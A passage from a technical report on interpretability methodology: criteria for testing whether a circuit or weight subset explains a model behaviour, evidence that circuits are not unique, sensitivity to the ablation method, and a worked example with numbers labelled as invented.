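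Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for checking a circuit and applied them to the 26 attention heads they had identified in GPT-2 small. They scored the circuit by replacing the outputs of all other heads with averages and measuring the average logit difference between the right and wrong names.

- Faithfulness: F(C) is close to F(M).
- Completeness: for every subset K of the circuit, F(C without K) is close to F(M without K).
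- Minimality: for every component v of the circuit, there is some K such that removing v after K changes the circuit's score noticeably.

The completeness criterion detects redundancy. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, either of which can produce the answer. C₁ alone is faithful, but it is incomplete because removing all its components leaves an empty circuit that fails, while the full model without those components still succeeds by using C₂. The two circuits together are complete, and they are also minimal because each component of one affects the result once the other is removed.

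Applied to a weight update, the completeness criterion includes both the retention and reversion tests. If K is empty, the criterion compares the base model plus S with the tuned model, which is the retention test. If K is all of S, it compares the base model with the tuned model minus S, which is the reversion test. These two models match only if reverting S removes the behaviour.

Completeness also covers every K in between. In the earlier four-group example, where the behaviour needs either a and b or c and d, the set {a, b, c} is both sufficient and necessary. But it is incomplete, because when a is removed, {b, c} fails while the rest of the update, {b, c, d}, still works. It isn't minimal either, since c never makes a difference within it. In this example, only the whole update meets all three criteria.

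Chang and Bergen's study of bigram subnetworks similarly treats faithfulness as close to sufficiency, and completeness as implying both sufficiency and necessity. Minimality is independent of both sufficiency and necessity, because a whole model is trivially necessary and sufficient for everything it does without being minimal. They call their subnetworks minimal but not necessarily complete, because other parameters might also reproduce the one-word predictions.

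One suggestion is to test sufficiency and necessity instead of completeness, which is usually impractical to test in full because even 26 heads have 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues therefore tested completeness on a sample of subsets. Their circuit alone produced 87 per cent of the model's logit difference, and removing random subsets or whole classes of heads affected the circuit and the model similarly. They then chose components to remove one at a time, making the gap between the circuit and the model as large as possible. This produced gaps of up to 3.09, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56, which showed that the circuit was missing something the easier tests had not revealed.

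### Circuits that are not unique

More than one circuit can do well on the usual tests for the same behaviour. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) returned to the task in which GPT-2 chooses the right name. The researchers treated the model as a graph of about 32,500 connections, or edges, between its components, and set every edge outside a circuit to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

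Circuits A and B have 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each produced the right name every time, but they share only 96 edges, or 4.1 per cent of all the edges that appear in either. On eight other tasks, the same method found pairs of circuits that each scored above 91 per cent and overlapped by 5 to 11 per cent. By the tests used here, A and B belong to what Joshi and colleagues call an equivalence class, a group of explanations that the available tests cannot tell apart.

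The network scored 46.2 per cent without A's edges and 45.8 per cent without B's, about what guessing between two names would give. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes scoring both a circuit and its complement (the rest of the network) as standard practice, and treats a low score for the complement as evidence that the circuit is necessary. But a low score doesn't show that the circuit is unique. Deleting A also deletes the 96 edges it shares with B, which may be enough to disable B. Other edges in the complement might also interfere with what is left of B.

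Chen and colleagues conclude that repeated searches do not converge on a common core, but their results are compatible with a small one. A and B share twice as many edges as the 46 or so expected from two random sets of the same sizes. Across 20 searches with the penalty, 11 edges appeared in every circuit, whereas random selection would almost certainly have produced none. Circuits made up only of such shared edges scored over 90 per cent, even when reduced to 11 edges.

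The researchers then reduced the 11 edges to three, which scored 86.7 per cent on their own. Whether these three edges are necessary depends on which other edges are removed and how the task is defined. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher. Removing any two lowered it to about 31 per cent, well below chance, so the remaining edges pushed the model towards the wrong name. When the researchers barred the search from using any of the three, it found no circuit that scored above 80 per cent. But when they split the prompts by the order of the names and searched each half separately, they found sparse, accurate circuits without those edges.

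*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual circuit search averages scores over all the examples and returns one circuit, without checking whether the model processes the examples in the same way.

The three edges may also reach the answer by a shortcut. They run from the input to the first MLP, then to an attention head in layer 10, then to the output. Wang and colleagues classified that head as a Negative Name Mover, which lowers the scores of the names it attends to. With its other inputs set to zero, the head might attend to every word equally. It would then suppress the repeated name twice and the other name once, so the other name, which is the right answer, would have the higher score. If so, the edges are sufficient for the task but are little evidence of how the intact model does it.

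Other search methods are also sensitive to details that should not matter. For example, ACDC tries removing edges one at a time and keeps each removal that barely changes the output. Chen and colleagues varied the order in which ACDC tried the heads within each layer, and the resulting circuits had 353 edges on average. Of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 174 appeared in all of them. The search result in the four-group example also depended on the order of the search.

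Measuring more of the behaviour seems to leave fewer candidate circuits. When Edge Pruning searched for circuits using only the task, the least similar pair overlapped by 6 per cent. The overlap rose to 34 per cent when the circuits also had to match the model's probabilities for all other words. Both this search and the one with the overlap penalty train a mask on the task, so that training may account for part of some circuits' success, as it does for masks on untrained networks.

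### Scores that depend on the ablation method

The result of a circuit test also depends on how the researcher disables everything else. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices:

- how finely to divide the model;
- whether to replace a component's whole output or only what it sends along particular connections;
- what to put in its place;
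- at which tokens to do so;
- whether to destroy a signal or restore it;
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it.

No two of the seven published studies they compared had made the same choices. They found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to these choices, and they argue that the ablation method partly determines what task the circuit has to perform. Replacing outputs with their average over similar sentences removes what differs between the sentences, such as the names, but keeps what they share, such as the grammar. Setting outputs to zero removes both, so the circuit has to supply the grammar as well. In Chen and colleagues' tests of ACDC at a fixed removal threshold, the circuits averaged 353 edges when the removed edges carried signals from another prompt and 2,195 when they carried zeros.

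Researchers who revert weights have fewer of these choices to make, because the replacement values come from the base model. They still have to choose the base model, the groups of parameters, the test inputs and the score.

### A procedure for testing a location

Much of the following procedure comes from the sequence of tests that Liao and colleagues recommend at the end of their CLIP study. They propose specifying the mask and its biases, pairing each reversion with a retention, reporting a continuous measure, and comparing the chosen part with matched random subsets. To address problems in the experiments described so far, this report adds a requirement for exact complements, a control for update size, and steps 5 to 7.

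1. Write down which parameters belong to S, including biases and the parameters of normalisation layers. Every other parameter that changed belongs to R, the rest of the update.
2. Build base plus S and tuned minus S from that one list. Test them on the same examples as the base and tuned models. Each bias must belong to the same part in both tests, or the identity between cost and recovery fails.
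3. Report the raw scores, the recovery and the cost, and repeat all three with a continuous measure such as the margin.
4. Compare S with random subsets that have the same number of parameters in each layer, then with random subsets whose total change is also as large. If a search chose S, run the same search on an unrelated update.
5. Search R for a second sufficient subset.
6. Repeat the fine-tuning with other random seeds, and repeat the analysis on each new model.
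7. Test other kinds of input, then train the hybrid models further on ordinary data and test them again.

Random controls can support a weaker claim than a researcher wants to make. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) defines "partial necessity" to mean that removing a circuit does more damage than removing most random circuits. If removing a subset of the update reduces the gain from fine-tuning by 5 per cent, and removing random subsets reduces it by 1 per cent, the subset would pass this test even though the behaviour hardly depends on it.

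As a control for their search, Chang and Bergen looked for a bigram subnetwork in a billion-parameter model whose weights were all random except for its trained word embeddings. The subnetwork's predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with bigram predictions, which use only the current word, compared with 0.987 for a subnetwork of the fully trained model. Neither search had to find a small subnetwork, and searches without that requirement typically kept about half the parameters. In this setting, the search reproduced bigram predictions almost equally well whether or not the other layers had been trained. Their removal test is better evidence that the much smaller subnetworks they found in trained models matter. Removing the bigram subnetwork made a trained model repeat a single common word, whereas removing a random subnetwork of the same size and layout had almost no effect.

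### What a failed search shows

Step 5 has no natural end because there are too many subsets to test. An update divided into 100 groups has about 17 trillion subsets of ten groups, and testing them all at one second each would take more than half a million years. Practical searches follow a gradient or change one group at a time, so they test only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, but even these searches can be slow. Each bigram mask took Chang and Bergen between 4 and 12 hours on one graphics card, so 20 repeats would take between three and ten days.

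Finding a second sufficient subset disproves a claim of uniqueness, but how much a failed search supports the claim depends on how good the search is. Suppose each run has a one in ten chance of finding a second subset if one exists. Ten independent runs would then all fail 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰), so a researcher who initially thought a second subset as likely as not should still give it a probability of about 26 per cent (0.35 / 1.35). That probability should be higher if the runs share a weakness, such as starting from the weights that changed most. The search method mattered in tests of completeness in GPT-2, where random sampling found no large gap but a greedy search did.

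A researcher can estimate a search's success rate by trying it on an update that has two known sufficient subsets. Another check, which takes less work, is to rerun the search from new random starting points and count how often it finds the subset S again or another that is equally good.

Reverting S partly tests whether other subsets of the update can also produce the behaviour, without a search for them. If tuned minus S keeps the behaviour, S isn't the only part that can produce it, even if every search for a small alternative fails. If the behaviour disappears, another subset that shares a few parameters with S might still produce it, as circuits A and B illustrate. Ruling that out requires the member-by-member reversions described earlier.

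### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher fine-tunes a language model to decline requests for legal advice and tests it on 1,000 requests in English. A search selects 1 per cent of the parameters as S. The continuous measure is the average log-odds of declining, which is positive when the model is more likely to decline than to answer.

| Model | Requests declined (%) | Average log-odds |
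|---|---|---|
| base | 4 | −3.0 |
| base plus S | 85 | 1.4 |
| tuned minus S | 89.5 | 2.0 |
| tuned | 94 | 5.0 |

Fine-tuning raised the share of requests the model declined by 90 percentage points. Applying only S, which is 1 per cent of the update, to the original model raised the share by 81 points, or 0.90 of that gain. Reverting S in the fine-tuned model lowered the share by 4.5 points, or 0.05 of the gain. Reverting S leaves the other 99 per cent of the update in place, so that part recovers 0.95 of the gain without S, and S cannot be the only part that produces the behaviour.

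In log-odds, S recovers 4.4 / 8 = 0.55 of the gain, and reverting it removes 3 / 8 = 0.375. The difference between these fractions is 0.175, compared with 0.85 when each request was counted as simply declined or answered, so most of the earlier difference came from that way of counting. S contributes substantially to the tuned model, but the model would still decline most requests without it.

Random subsets with the same number of parameters in each layer as S recover 0.01 of the gain in requests declined. The total change in S is three times as large, so the researcher triples the changes in the random subsets, and their recovery rises to 0.04. When the researcher runs the same search on an update from an unrelated fine-tune, the subset it finds recovers 0.10. Neither the size of the changes nor the search can therefore explain most of what S recovers.

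The researcher then searches the rest of the update four times. Three searches find nothing that recovers more than 0.4. The fourth finds T, a separate 1 per cent of the parameters that recovers 0.8. When the researcher reverts both S and T, the model still declines 70 per cent of requests, so S and T together do not account for all of the behaviour.

Four more fine-tunes with different seeds give similar results, including for the controls. Each has a 1 per cent subset that recovers between 0.85 and 0.92, and reverting that subset causes a loss of between 0.03 and 0.08. But the subsets mostly consist of different parameters. Any two share only about 5 per cent of their parameters, compared with the 1 per cent expected by chance.

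On requests in Spanish, S recovers only 60 per cent of the gain. After brief further training on ordinary conversations, the base model plus S declines 60 per cent of the English requests, while the tuned model still declines 92 per cent. The behaviour is therefore less general and less durable with S alone than with the full update.

At most, these results show that in five fine-tunes of this model, changes to a selected 1 per cent of the parameters were enough to reproduce about 90 per cent of the gain in declining English requests for legal advice. Matched random changes reproduced far less of the gain. Undoing the selected changes removed only about 5 per cent of it.

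These results don't justify saying that the model stores the behaviour in 1 per cent of its weights, because T and the rest of the update can also produce it, and in other training runs it is mostly located elsewhere. But that 1 per cent does matter in the tuned model, since undoing the update to those weights removes more than a third of the gain in log-odds.
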